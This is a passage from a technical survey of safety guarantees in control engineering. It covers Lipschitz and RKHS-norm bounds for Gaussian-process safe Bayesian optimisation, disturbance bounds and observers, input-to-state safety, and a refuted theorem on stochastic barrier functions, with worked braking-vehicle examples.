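R is the largest size of the state, and L₁ and L₂ satisfy |f(x)| ≤ L₁|x| + L₂. J bounds the derivatives of f, so it is a Lipschitz bound on the plant. The formula therefore derives a bound for the certificate from the plant's bound, which someone still has to supply.

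Sampling from a simulator is quick, and the simulator can return to any state. Kazemi and colleagues' estimator practically requires one, because it involves choosing the disturbances as well as the starting states, and disturbances such as wind can't be chosen on a physical system. If the simulator's equations are available, bounding their derivatives is safer than sampling them. Either way, the resulting constant describes the simulator. If the plant's behaviour differs from the simulator's by e(x), the plant's constant can be as large as the simulator's plus that of e, which can be large even when e is small. For example, 0.01 sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10.

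Designers have more control over the parts they build. If the plant's response has constants L_x for the state and L_u for the command, and the controller has a constant L_π, the constant of the closed loop is at most

L_x + L_u L_π.

If L_x = 1, L_u = 2 and L_π = 3, the closed-loop bound L_x + L_u L_π is 7. Training the controller with L_π limited to 1 lowers the bound to 3. Only L_π can be enforced by design, because L_x and L_u are properties of the plant. Methods that safely tune a controller using only a Lipschitz bound also need an outside source for that bound.

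### Contact and friction

Some machines have no finite Lipschitz constant. When a block slides on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5, friction accelerates it at 4.9 m/s² against its motion. Between velocities of 0.01 m/s to the right and 0.01 m/s to the left, the acceleration changes by 9.8 m/s², a slope of 490. At 0.001 m/s in each direction, the slope is 4,900. The slope grows without limit as the two velocities approach zero, so an estimate from data mainly reflects how close together the nearest samples on either side of zero are.

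Impacts, such as each footstep of a walking robot, cause similar jumps, even in models that update at fixed intervals. Suppose a ball reaches the floor at 2 m/s and rebounds at 1.8 m/s. If two such balls are dropped together from slightly different heights, there is a moment when the lower one has just bounced and the higher one is about to land. Their velocities then differ by 3.8 m/s, however small the difference in starting height.

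Chakrabarty and colleagues list friction and contact among the effects that models tend to leave out. Yet their method assumes the unmodelled part of the plant has a finite Lipschitz constant everywhere, which rules out dry friction and hard impacts.

Many simulators replace a hard contact with a stiff spring, which has a finite Lipschitz constant. For a 1-kilogram object and a spring of 100,000 newtons per metre, the acceleration changes by 100,000 m/s² per metre of compression. If q in the covering argument had a constant that large instead of 10, the team would need 500,000 samples per variable instead of 50. The constant may also reflect a stiffness chosen to keep the simulation running smoothly, and a real steel surface could be stiffer.

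A better approach is to divide the states into regions, such as sliding left and sliding right, or touching and not touching. Each region can have its own finite Lipschitz constant, and the proof covers the jumps between regions separately. This requires knowing where the boundaries are, which is easy for a block that changes direction but hard for a robot's foot on uneven ground.

Another option is to treat friction as a disturbance of limited size, which needs no Lipschitz bound but makes the certificate more conservative. For example, dry friction of up to 0.2 m/s² helps the vehicle approaching the wall to stop. A disturbance bound of 0.2 m/s² doesn't specify a direction, so the certificate must also cover a push towards the wall, and the safe set shrinks from p ≥ v²/2 to p ≥ v²/1.6.

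## Can the smoothness bound behind Gaussian-process guarantees be estimated?

A Lipschitz bound limits how steep an unknown function can be. Guarantees based on Gaussian processes instead need an upper limit on the function's RKHS norm, a different measure of roughness. Users have to supply either bound themselves, but the RKHS bound is harder to guess because the norm has no simple physical meaning. Finite data cannot prove such a limit, but several recent methods estimate the norm under further assumptions.

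### Error bars from a kernel

Gaussian-process regression predicts a function's value at an untested input from measurements at other inputs. The user first picks a kernel k(x, x′), a formula for how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. A common choice is the squared exponential,

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)),

which equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly it falls. The method then computes a mean μ, which is the prediction, and a standard deviation σ, which measures the uncertainty:

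μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y and σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x).

Here y is the list of readings, and λ is the noise variance the user assumes. The matrix K contains the kernel values between the tested inputs, and the vector k(x) contains those between x and each tested input. The readings appear in μ but not in σ.

The earlier braking tests measured a deceleration of 1 m/s² at speeds of both 1 and 2 m/s. Let f be the deviation from 1 m/s² at each speed, so both readings of f are zero. With no noise and a length scale of 1 m/s, the predicted deviation is zero everywhere, and σ at 1.5 m/s is 0.17 m/s². With the same data and a length scale of 0.5 m/s, σ there is 0.59 m/s².

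### The assumed norm inside the bound

To turn σ into a guarantee about one fixed plant, a proof needs a limit on how complicated f can be. Each kernel defines a family of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The family consists of weighted sums of kernel bumps, f(x) = Σ αᵢk(x, xᵢ), and the limits of such sums. The RKHS norm of a sum is given by

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

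With a length scale of 1 m/s, a single bump of height 0.17 has a norm of 0.17. A function that is zero at 1 and 2 m/s but dips by 0.17 at 1.5 m/s has a norm of at least 1, because wide bumps can only produce such a narrow dip if they are large and nearly cancel. The norm therefore depends on both how large a function is and how sharply it varies.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give an error bound that a computer can evaluate. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every input and after every measurement,

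|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x), where β = B + (R/√λ)√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

R limits the spread of the noise, and B is an upper bound on the RKHS norm of f. The tested inputs and the user's settings determine the rest of the formula. In the noise-free braking example, β equals B. The deceleration at 1.5 m/s is within 0.17 m/s² of the prediction if B = 1, but only within 0.87 m/s² if B = 5. Both values of B are consistent with the two readings.

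Recent work has relaxed the assumption about noise but still relies on B. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, split the error into one part, proportional to B, that comes from gaps in the data and another that comes from noise. Their bounds cover correlated noise and several kinds of non-Gaussian noise, including some with frequent large errors. They acknowledge that a wrong kernel or a wrong B remains a problem. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) also allows a wider range of noise but assumes the norm is known.

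### How SafeOpt and safety filters use the bound

Bayesian optimisation tunes a controller by running experiments and using a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to choose which settings to try next. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that did this on real hardware. Safe Bayesian optimisation must avoid dangerous settings throughout the tuning.

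The best-known safe algorithm is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. Here f(a) is the controller's performance with setting a, and a setting is safe if f(a) is at least some threshold c. The user supplies at least one safe setting to start from. After each experiment, the algorithm adds every setting a′ for which some setting a in the safe set satisfies

μ(a) − βσ(a) − L|a − a′| ≥ c,

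where L is a Lipschitz bound on f. The algorithm then looks for safe settings that might be the best or might allow the safe set to grow, and tries the one with the widest error bar. If β is too small, the supposed lower bound μ − βσ can be higher than the true performance, and the algorithm may try an unsafe setting.

Learned safety filters subtract the same kind of margin from a predicted motion. In a simulated example from Teutsch and colleagues, the next state is 0.5x + u − 1 + f(x), where f is unknown. The filter accepts a command u only if

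0.5x + u − 1 + μ(x) − η(x) ≥ 0.05x,

where η is their error bound. For positive x, this is the discrete-time barrier condition with h = x. A smaller η leaves more states with a permitted command, and the new bound did better on this measure than two older ones once there were plenty of data. All three bounds used B = 1.

### Unsafe runs with guessed constants

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, describe two faults in how engineers apply SafeOpt. The first is that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation replaced the proved β with a guess. Their 2024 paper lists published robotics and control studies that set β to 2, 3 or 4. Older formulas for β were often hard to compute or too conservative to be useful, but no proof supports a guessed value. The second is that even the proved formula needs the smoothness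 bound B, and they know of no way to derive B from ordinary engineering knowledge.

Mathematicians can express the norm in many ways. For common kernels, it is a kind of energy that gives extra weight to rapid oscillations. But an engineer who knows a motor's maximum torque or a spring's stiffness cannot convert that knowledge into a value of B. Choosing a very large B does not solve this, because the error bars may become too wide for the algorithm to explore, and nobody can judge what counts as very large without a sense of the norm's scale.

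The 2024 experiments measured the effect of both faults. The researchers generated 100 random functions, each with a norm of exactly 10. They first tested the error bars alone, using β = 2 and 10,000 noisy data sets per function. On average, the true function fell outside the error bars at one or more points in 27% of the data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points, so β = 2 worked far better for some functions than for others.

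They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function. The runs with a stated B used the proved formula with δ = 0.01, which permits unsafe experiments in at most 1% of runs. The last row shows the results for their own Lipschitz-only algorithm.

| Setting | Unsafe runs, average (%) | Unsafe runs, worst function (%) | Runs that never started (%) | Final performance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95 | 28.62 | 1.93 | 88.75 |
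| B = 2.5 | 0.86 | 13.38 | 3.16 | 88.76 |
| B = 10 (true norm) | 0 | 0 | 30.40 | 82.45 |
| B = 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34 | 76.69 |
| Lipschitz-only | 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 90.90 |

With B = 2.5, more than 13% of runs were unsafe on the worst function, although the average across functions was 0.86%, below the permitted 1%. The guarantee should hold for each function separately. An engineer tuning one machine has only one function, so they cannot rely on the average.

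The table also shows why engineers might be tempted to underestimate the norm. With B set to the true norm, no run was unsafe, but 30% never started and final performance was lower. Setting B to twice the true norm stopped 68% of runs.

### Replacing the norm with a Lipschitz bound

Fiedler and his co-authors' alternative is Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, or LoSBO. It keeps the Gaussian process for deciding which safe setting to try next but no longer uses it to decide what is safe. After trying setting a and reading performance y, LoSBO adds every setting a′ that satisfies

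y − E − L|a − a′| ≥ c,

where E is the largest possible measurement error. The proof is short: the true performance at a is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L|a − a′| on the way to a′. If both limits are correct and the starting settings are safe, every experiment is safe, not just most of them. The user can change β or the kernel freely, because neither affects safety.

For example, suppose the threshold is 0, the reading is 0.5, E is 0.1 and L is 2. LoSBO then accepts settings up to 0.2 away. If the true Lipschitz constant is 4, performance at that distance could be as low as −0.4.

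SafeOpt already needed L, so LoSBO removes one premise and adds only the requirement that the noise have a hard limit. The experiments did not test a wrong L. The researchers set L by measuring the steepest slope of each known test function on a fine grid and adding 10%, which nobody can do with an unknown plant. For real plants, they suggest deriving L from physics or detailed simulations. They have not proved that LoSBO will explore well, and they suspect it could fail to in unusual cases.

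SafeOpt and LoSBO both search a grid of settings, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters. The same researchers offer a variant that needs no grid, because the safe set is a union of balls around the settings already tried, so it can search each ball directly. Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues extended LoSBO to several safety constraints in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) and used it to tune a path-following controller on a real test vehicle.

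Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that the noise limit and the Lipschitz constant are also unknown, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating an RKHS norm. The objection is fair if both the constant and the norm have to be estimated from data. But engineers can sometimes derive a Lipschitz constant from physical laws, and Fiedler and his co-authors know of no realistic case where engineers can derive the norm that way.

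### Data bound the norm only from below

Many functions pass through any finite set of noise-free readings. Among those in the kernel's family, the one with the smallest norm is called the minimum-norm interpolant. Its norm is the square root of yᵀK⁻¹y. The true function also passes through the readings, so its norm is at least as large.

There is no corresponding upper bound. Adding a function that is zero at every tested input changes none of the readings but can make the norm arbitrarily large. In the braking example, both readings are zero, so the interpolant is zero everywhere and the lower bound is zero. But a dip of 0.87 m/s² halfway between the tests would produce the same readings, and it needs a norm of about 5.

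The lower bound can still prove that a proposed B is too small, as it does for the filter example from Teutsch and colleagues. The unknown function in that example is exp(−x²) sin(10x), and the kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²/0.005). At x = 0.157 and x = −0.157, the function is 0.976 and −0.976. The kernel value between these points is practically zero, so the interpolant's norm is √(0.976² + 0.976²), or 1.38. Adding the next four peaks and troughs raises it to 1.94. The true norm is therefore at least 1.94, so the published B of 1 is too small. The filter's margins may still have been wide enough, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

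### Extrapolating how the norm grows

As samples accumulate, the interpolant's norm rises towards the true one. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, estimate where it will level off. Their first algorithm has four steps:

1. Sample the function on a series of increasingly fine, roughly even grids. For each grid, compute r, the greatest distance from any input to the nearest sample.
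2. Compute N, the norm of the minimum-norm interpolant, for each grid.
3. Fit the curve N² = p − q·rᵇ to the results, where p, q and b are adjustable.
4. Extend the curve to r = 0 and report √p as the norm.

Suppose r is 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on three grids, and N² is 15, 17.5 and 18.75. The curve N² = 20 − 12.5r fits exactly and gives N² = 20 at r = 0, so the estimated norm is √20, or about 4.47. The finest grid alone would give 4.33.

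The shape of the curve comes from a theorem. The interpolant s and the remaining error f − s are at right angles in the RKHS, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f − s‖².

If f is smoother than membership in the RKHS requires, the norm of the error shrinks at least as fast as some power of r. This faster convergence is the "superconvergence" of the title. Wenzel and two co-authors also prove the converse, that convergence at such a rate implies the extra smoothness. The observed rate is therefore evidence of how smooth f is.

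The second algorithm is meant to give an upper bound. It requires each grid to contain the previous one and measures how much the interpolant changes from one grid to the next. It fits a power law to these changes, uses the fit to sum them over an infinite sequence of finer grids, and adds the total to the first N². In the example, N² rises by 2.5 and then 1.25. If the increases keep halving, they total 5, so the squared norm is again 15 + 5 = 20.

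Both algorithms assume noise-free readings and safe access to the whole region. They also need a kernel of limited smoothness (a Sobolev kernel), such as a Matérn kernel, so they can't use the popular squared exponential kernel. The function must have the extra smoothness, but the user doesn't need to know how much. The method needs dense grids, so it is practical only when there are few input variables.

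Wenzel and colleagues tested it on six functions of one variable, with up to 513 samples, and three functions of two variables, with up to 6,561. For sin(2πx) on [−1, 1], they compared the estimates with the exact norms for three Matérn kernels, listed here from roughest to smoothest.

| Kernel | First algorithm | Second algorithm | True norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn 0 | 4.49859 | 4.49873 | 4.49880 |
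| Matérn 1 | 21.18989 | 21.28833 | 21.19207 |
| Matérn 2 | 64.73353 | 65.03068 | 64.68946 |

In the 16 one-variable cases with a finite known norm, the first algorithm was within about 0.1% of the true value and the second within about 0.6%. According to the paper, the second always gave an upper bound, but in the first row its result is 0.00007 below the true norm. This tiny error shows that the result is an estimate rather than a proved bound.

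The table also shows that the norm depends on the kernel as well as the function. The same sine wave has a norm of 4.5 with one kernel and 64.7 with another. The function |x|, which has a sharp corner at zero, has a norm of 1.53 with Matérn 0 and an infinite norm with the two smoother kernels. If a real brake's response has such a corner, no value of B is large enough for those kernels.

Wenzel and colleagues acknowledge that their use of the theorem is partly heuristic, because the theorem describes the limit of an infinitely fine grid. They compare this to the use of the normal distribution in statistics, where a result that is exact for infinitely many samples serves as an approximation for finitely many. The 513 samples in one dimension are about 0.004 apart, so a dip that fitted between two of them would change neither estimate.

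Their control example suits these premises better than an unknown plant would. They estimate the norm of a control law for a simulated chemical reactor. Computing the law's command at any state requires solving an optimisation problem, which is slow but can be done offline without noise or danger. They aim to replace the law with a faster approximation and bound the error. The first algorithm gave a norm of 45.96. With an approximation based on 50 points, the error bound held at every point checked on a 100-by-100 grid. This is encouraging but does not strictly test the norm, since the bound might also have held with a smaller value.

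### Estimating the norm from noisy experiments

A real plant gives noisy readings, and the engineer can collect them only at safe settings. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) presents a safe optimisation algorithm that estimates an upper bound on the norm from such readings. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) improve the method and add a safety proof.

After each experiment, the newer algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the readings to within the noise. Each is a sum of hundreds of kernel bumps, so its norm is easy to compute. The algorithm discards the largest norms (at most nearly 80 with the paper's settings) and sets B to the largest one left. A separate estimate from a neural network can only raise B.

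The theorem assumes that the true function's norm and the 1,000 random norms are independent draws from the same distribution. Under this assumption, it guarantees with 99% confidence that B is large enough with probability at least 90%. Combined with the 99% reliability of the error bars, this gives a safety guarantee of about 89%, which is low for a machine that could injure someone.

The extension from one experiment to a series is also doubtful. In the proof, the algorithm keeps the smallest estimate so far, so each new estimate is another chance for B to be too low. If 30 estimates each had an independent 10% chance of being too low, the smallest would be too low 96% of the time. Successive estimates are not independent, but the proof does not show that they are dependent enough to prevent this.

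In simulations, B was too small for only two of 200 test functions. But the test functions were sums of randomly placed kernel bumps, like the random functions that the algorithm generates, so the result is weak evidence that B would be large enough for a plant that behaves differently from both.

Safe data can also miss the roughest part of the function. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a at every step. Starting from 1, the state after 100,000 steps is almost zero if a = 0.9999 but about 22,000 if a = 1.0001. Performance therefore changes abruptly at the edge of stability, and a safe algorithm must not collect data beyond it. To avoid using one very large B everywhere, they estimate separate norms for small regions around the tested settings, but safe data can still miss the roughest part of a region that crosses the edge.

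The method was also tested on a physical Furuta pendulum, which balances upright at the end of a rotating arm. The algorithm tuned two of the controller's settings over 30 experiments. All were safe, and the controller improved considerably. The method can therefore work on a real machine, but nobody knows the true norm for that pendulum, so the test cannot show whether B exceeded it. Even if the experiments were independent, 30 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%, at 95% confidence.

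### Treating the plant as a random draw

Tokmak and colleagues concede that their assumption essentially puts them in a Bayesian setting, where the unknown function f is random. A more direct Bayesian approach assumes that f is drawn at random from the Gaussian process that the kernel defines. At any single input, the true value then lies within about two standard deviations of the prediction with 95% probability, and B is not needed. A guarantee for all inputs at once needs wider error bars. Lederer and colleagues derived such a guarantee in 2019 by combining a grid with Lipschitz bounds that hold with high probability for functions drawn from the process.

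With a correct B, the earlier bound holds for each function separately, and only the noise is random. In the Bayesian bound the function is random too, so the bound holds for most functions the process could produce, but not necessarily all. If a vehicle's brakes are among the exceptions, tests on that vehicle could violate the bound repeatedly. Fiedler and his co-authors therefore consider the Bayesian approach unsuitable for SafeOpt, which has to be safe on one fixed machine.

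The Bayesian premise is not simply a weaker form of the norm bound. With the usual kernels, a function drawn from the Gaussian process has an infinite RKHS norm with probability one, so no finite B would cover it. A manufacturer could test many vehicles from one production line to see whether their brakes vary as the chosen process predicts, but the builder of a single prototype can't.

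## What if disturbances exceed the assumed bound?

The disturbance bound covers forces that the model leaves out, such as wind or a slope. If a disturbance exceeds the bound, the proof gives no guarantee.

### How a bound becomes a margin

In the braking example, the designer subtracts the assumed bound on a tailwind from the available braking. A bound of 0.1 m/s² leaves 0.9 m/s², so stopping from 2 m/s takes 2.22 metres instead of 2.

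The table shows what happens if the vehicle starts at 2 m/s on the edge of its supposed safe set and a gust of 0.3 m/s² lasts until the vehicle reaches the wall.

| Assumed bound (m/s²) | Distance allowed (m) | Impact speed in the gust (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 2.22 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 2.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 2.86 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 0 |

With an assumed bound of 0.1, the vehicle actually slows at 0.7 m/s². Its squared impact speed is 4 − 2 × 0.7 × 2.22 = 0.89, so it hits at 0.94 m/s.

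Exceeding the bound does not always cause a crash, because the outcome also depends on how long the disturbance lasts, and the bound limits only its size. If the same gust lasts 0.3 seconds and the air is then still, the vehicle stops 5 centimetres from the wall, but if the gust lasts 0.5 seconds, the vehicle hits the wall at 0.32 m/s.

A designer could choose a large bound, but this shrinks the set of states that can be certified as safe. A bound of 0.5 m/s² doubles the stopping distance, and with a bound of 1 m/s² no approaching vehicle counts as safe. Modares and colleagues likewise could not certify even a small box with a bound of 0.03.

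### Letting the guarantee weaken gradually

Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, proposed a guarantee that weakens as the disturbance grows instead of disappearing. A set is input-to-state safe if the system always stays in a somewhat larger set,

h(x) + γ(δ) ≥ 0,

where δ is the largest disturbance that occurs and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0.

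An ordinary safe controller may lack this property. Kolathaya and Ames give the example of the plant dx/dt = −x + x²u, where x must stay at or below 2. The command u = 0 is safe because x then shrinks towards zero. But adding a constant disturbance of 1 to the command makes x grow from 2 to infinity in about 0.69 units of time. They instead use u = −x², which guarantees that x never exceeds 2 + δ²/4 for disturbances up to δ, or 2.25 for a disturbance of 1. This guarantee is cautious, because at x = 2 the state changes at a rate of at most 4δ − 18, so x can't pass 2 unless the disturbance exceeds 4.5.

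For control-affine plants in general, the method tightens the barrier condition to

L_f h + L_g h u ≥ −αh + |L_g h|²/ε,

where α and ε are positive constants. A disturbance that adds to the command can lower the rate of change of h by at most |L_g h|δ. The extra term offsets all but εδ²/4 of this, so h never falls below −εδ²/(4α). The designer can build the filter without knowing δ, but needs δ to work out what the filter guarantees. Doubling the disturbance quadruples the possible violation.

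A road test in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) shows how weak such a guarantee can be. An automated heavy truck had to keep its distance from a vehicle that braked hard, but with an ordinary CBF filter it repeatedly came closer than the required distance. The truck's actual acceleration differed from the commanded one by up to about 4 m/s², so the researchers set δ to 4.5 m/s² and used the tightened condition.

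The quantity h is the gap to the vehicle ahead minus a required distance, which is at most 36 metres at speeds up to 20 m/s. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.8, the lowest h in the test runs was 22 metres, well inside the safe set. But the formula guarantees only that h stays above −40.5 metres. At those speeds, h would be no lower than −36 metres when the gap reaches zero, so the guarantee allows a collision.

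The definition also puts no limit on the command, but the vehicle approaching the wall cannot brake any harder once it is at the edge of its safe set. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the method to humanoid robots, again for bounded disturbances that add to the command.

### Estimating the disturbance during operation

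A disturbance observer compares the actual rate of change of h with the rate that the model predicts, and uses the difference to estimate the disturbance. Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Disturbance Observers for Robust Safety-critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, put this estimate, b̂, into the barrier condition with a margin σ for its error:

L_f h + L_g h u + b̂ ≥ −αh + σ.

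They assume that the true effect of the disturbance on dh/dt changes no faster than a known rate r. If the observer has gain k and an initial error e₀, its error after t seconds is at most

(|e₀| − r/k)e^(−kt) + r/k.

The first term fades, but r/k remains because the estimate always lags behind a changing disturbance. The system is safe if σ is at least as large as both |e₀| and r/k. A margin that covers only r/k is enough if k exceeds α and the system starts far enough inside the safe set.

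Their simulated truck drives over hills whose slope varies by up to 10° either way every 20 seconds. They choose k so that r/k is 1 m/s, and start with an estimate that is wrong by 10 m/s. With σ = 10, the truck is safe, but h settles near σ/α, so the truck ends up about 40 metres farther back than necessary. With σ = 1, a truck that starts on the edge of the safe set leaves it, while one that starts about 11 metres inside stays safe.

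The method still needs a limit on the size of the disturbance, because without one nobody can bound the initial error. A higher gain reduces the remaining error, but Alan and colleagues warn that it can make the system unstable if the actuators have an unmodelled delay.

Limiting how fast the disturbance can change is also a strong assumption. *Robust Safe Control Synthesis with Disturbance Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2022) and *Disturbance Observer-Parameterized Control Barrier Function with Adaptive Safety Bounds* (2024) both rely on it. In *Disturbance Rejection Control Barrier Functions*, Wang, Xiao and Zhang (2025) object that wind gusts typically have no well-defined rate of change. Their filter needs no rate limit, and the disturbance must be bounded but the bound need not be known. In place of the bound, they use a term that grows towards infinity as the state nears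 the edge of the safe set. The 1size of the filter's commands then depends on a disturbance whose bound is unknown, and their theorem assumes that the actuators can deliver any command the filter produces.

Even an observer that measured the sustained gust perfectly would not save the vehicle, because at 2.22 metres and 2 m/s the vehicle is already braking fully. It should have started braking earlier, which would have required a correct bound in advance.

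### Model error depends on the controller

The disturbance in the truck test came from the truck's own engine and brakes, which responded to commands late and imperfectly. Unlike wind, this kind of error depends on the state and the command, so a bound measured under one controller may be too small under another.

Suppose the vehicle's brakes deliver only 80% of each command. A team tests them with a controller that never commands more than 0.5 m/s². The largest error is 0.1 m/s², so the team adopts that as its disturbance bound. The safety filter later commands the full 1 m/s² at the edge of the safe set, and the error is 0.2 m/s². The vehicle hits the wall at 0.67 m/s, although the team measured correctly and the brakes have not changed.

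The truck researchers took a similar risk when they measured the error under the ordinary filter and applied the resulting bound to the tightened filter, which sends different commands. If the tightened filter had changed its commands more abruptly, the error could have exceeded the bound of 4.5 m/s².

Observers have a related problem when the error depends on the state. The error then changes faster when the state does, and how fast the state changes depends on the commands, which depend on the observer's own estimate. So the assumed limit on the error's rate of change is partly an assumption about a closed loop that the designer has not yet built. The hill example avoids this because the slope depends only on time.

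A disturbance bound that holds for any controller must cover every state and permitted command. Extending it to untested states and commands again requires a Lipschitz or RKHS bound.

### Taking the largest recorded value

For a truly external disturbance, the obvious estimate of the bound is the largest value on record. Suppose a team takes 10,000 independent measurements under constant conditions. The next measurement is as likely as any other to be the largest of all 10,001, so it has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the recorded maximum. On average, the disturbance will therefore exceed this bound about once in a period as long as the recording, which is 200 seconds at 50 measurements a second. The true rate for a particular recording may be higher, and the team can say with 95% confidence only that it is below about 3 in 10,000.

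Raising the assumed bound helps, but how much it helps depends on how quickly large disturbances become rare. If disturbances follow a normal distribution, raising the bound by 28% cuts the chance of exceeding it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. If the chance falls only with the inverse square of their size, the same reduction requires a bound ten times as large. A recording of 10,000 measurements contains, on average, only one value beyond the 1-in-10,000 level, which is too little data to show the shape of the distribution there.

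Real measurements are rarely independent. If each gust lasts 10 seconds, a 200-second recording contains only about 20 gusts, however often the sensor takes a reading. The chance that the next gust exceeds the strongest one in the recording is then about 1 in 21. That excess could also last for the whole stop, which takes less than 10 seconds, whereas an excess of 0.2 m/s² for a fiftieth of a second would hardly affect the vehicle.

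These calculations also fail if conditions change. Recording for longer on calm days makes the estimate for calm days more precise but gives no information about storms. The road test used a truck without a trailer, so its 4.5 m/s² bound may not hold for the same truck with a load.

### Small risks over a long time

Some models of noise have no maximum at all. A normal distribution gives every size of disturbance some probability, so no finite bound is correct. The designer has to accept some chance of failure at each step, and these chances add up. If each step has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a million steps is

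1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

At 50 steps a second, a million steps take about five and a half hours. Keeping the total risk of failure to 1% over that time requires a failure chance of about one in 100 million per step. Any fixed, nonzero chance per step makes failure certain eventually, so a safety probability means little without a time limit.

### A theorem that promised certainty

Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, published a theorem that seemed to avoid this problem. In Clark's model, Brownian motion disturbs the plant. Brownian motion is a continuous random path with no preferred direction, and its displacement after t seconds follows a normal distribution with variance t. Let μ be the average rate of change of h, including a correction for the noise. The theorem states that if

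μ ≥ −h

wherever h is positive, the plant stays in the safe set for all time with probability one.

Clark and Fan (2023), in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*, showed that the theorem is false. Clark is also an author of the paper that stated it. The counterexample is Brownian motion with no controller, where the safe set is x ≥ 0 and h = x. The average rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −x throughout the safe set, so the theorem's condition holds and the path should never go below zero. But the path is as likely to move down as up. If it starts at 1, it has a 32% chance of reaching zero within one second and a 92% chance within 100 seconds.

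Without noise, the condition works because h changes smoothly, so stopping h from falling at the edge is enough. Over short times, Brownian motion moves the state much farther than a steady drift does. In 0.0001 seconds, a drift of 1 unit per second moves the state by 0.0001, while standard Brownian motion typically moves it by about 0.01. Controlling the average is therefore not enough to keep the path away from the edge.

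Clark's proof contains a subtle mistake. It splits time into alternating periods when h is above and below a chosen level, then establishes an inequality for each period in turn by induction. This covers all of time only if the crossing times increase without bound. But when a Brownian path reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely many times in any interval that follows, however short. The first crossing and all later ones therefore happen at the same instant, and the induction never gets past it.

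So and colleagues also give a corrected condition:

μ − s²/h ≥ −h²α₃(h),

where s is the strength of the noise in h, and α₃ is an increasing function with α₃(0) = 0. They obtain it from a reciprocal barrier function, which goes to infinity at the edge of the safe set. Clark had proved a probability-one theorem for these functions using the same kind of induction, and So and colleagues replace that proof with a valid one.

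The new term makes a large difference near the edge. With s = 1, the average push away from the edge must be about 10 when h is 0.1 and about 100 when h is 0.01. The push must grow at least as fast as 1/h as h shrinks, with a large enough constant. If it grows only in proportion to 1/√h, the state can still reach the edge, even though the push grows without limit.

*Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) shows how much noise can increase the control command needed near the edge of the safe set. In its example, the state x drifts at a rate of x + u and must stay below 1. Without noise, a command close to −1 is enough near the edge. With noise of strength 0.1, a reciprocal barrier function requires a command of about −2 at x = 0.99 and about −101 at x = 0.9999. (The paper mistakenly doubles the noise term;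 these figures use the correct one.) The paper also shows that the condition in Clark's theorem supports only a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, and that this bound shrinks exponentially with time. A stricter condition, under which h never falls on average, gives a bound that does not vanish. Because real actuators have limits, a designer can only prove a probability of safety below one when noise of this kind still acts at the edge of the safe set.

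According to So and colleagues, five later papers relied on the false guarantee. The controllers in those papers may still work well, but the claims that they are safe with probability one are now unproven. Testing the guarantee's premises would not have revealed the error, because the counterexample satisfies all of them.

### Worst-case and statistical bounds compared

A designer who accepts some risk can describe the noise by its mean and variance instead of its maximum. *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (Lavaei, 2025) compares the two approaches for plants with unknown coefficients. In both, a solver looks for a controller and a barrier function that satisfy a matrix inequality built from recorded data. The noise enters the inequality as a single number, and a larger number makes a solution harder to find. For noise spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2, the worst-case number is 0.2², or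 0.04, while the variance is 0.0133.

In a simulated spacecraft example, the noise on each of three axes lies between −0.15 and 0.15. The worst-case method uses 0.0225, the square of 0.15, and finds no controller. The statistical method finds one using 0.0175, the sum of a variance of 0.0075 and an allowance of 0.01 for estimation error. The comparison favors the worst-case method, because Lavaei's own formula for three axes gives a larger value, 0.0675.

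The resulting guarantee is modest. With 96% confidence in the data, the spacecraft has at least a 93% chance of staying safe for 20 steps. If the same figure applied to each block of 20 steps, the guaranteed probability after 200 steps would be 48%. Two other examples have guarantees of 92% and 95% over 100 steps. All the simulated paths Lavaei shows for them stay safe, so the true probabilities may be higher. Lavaei acknowledges that worst-case analysis can be the better choice when it finds a controller, because it leaves no risk as long as the bound holds.

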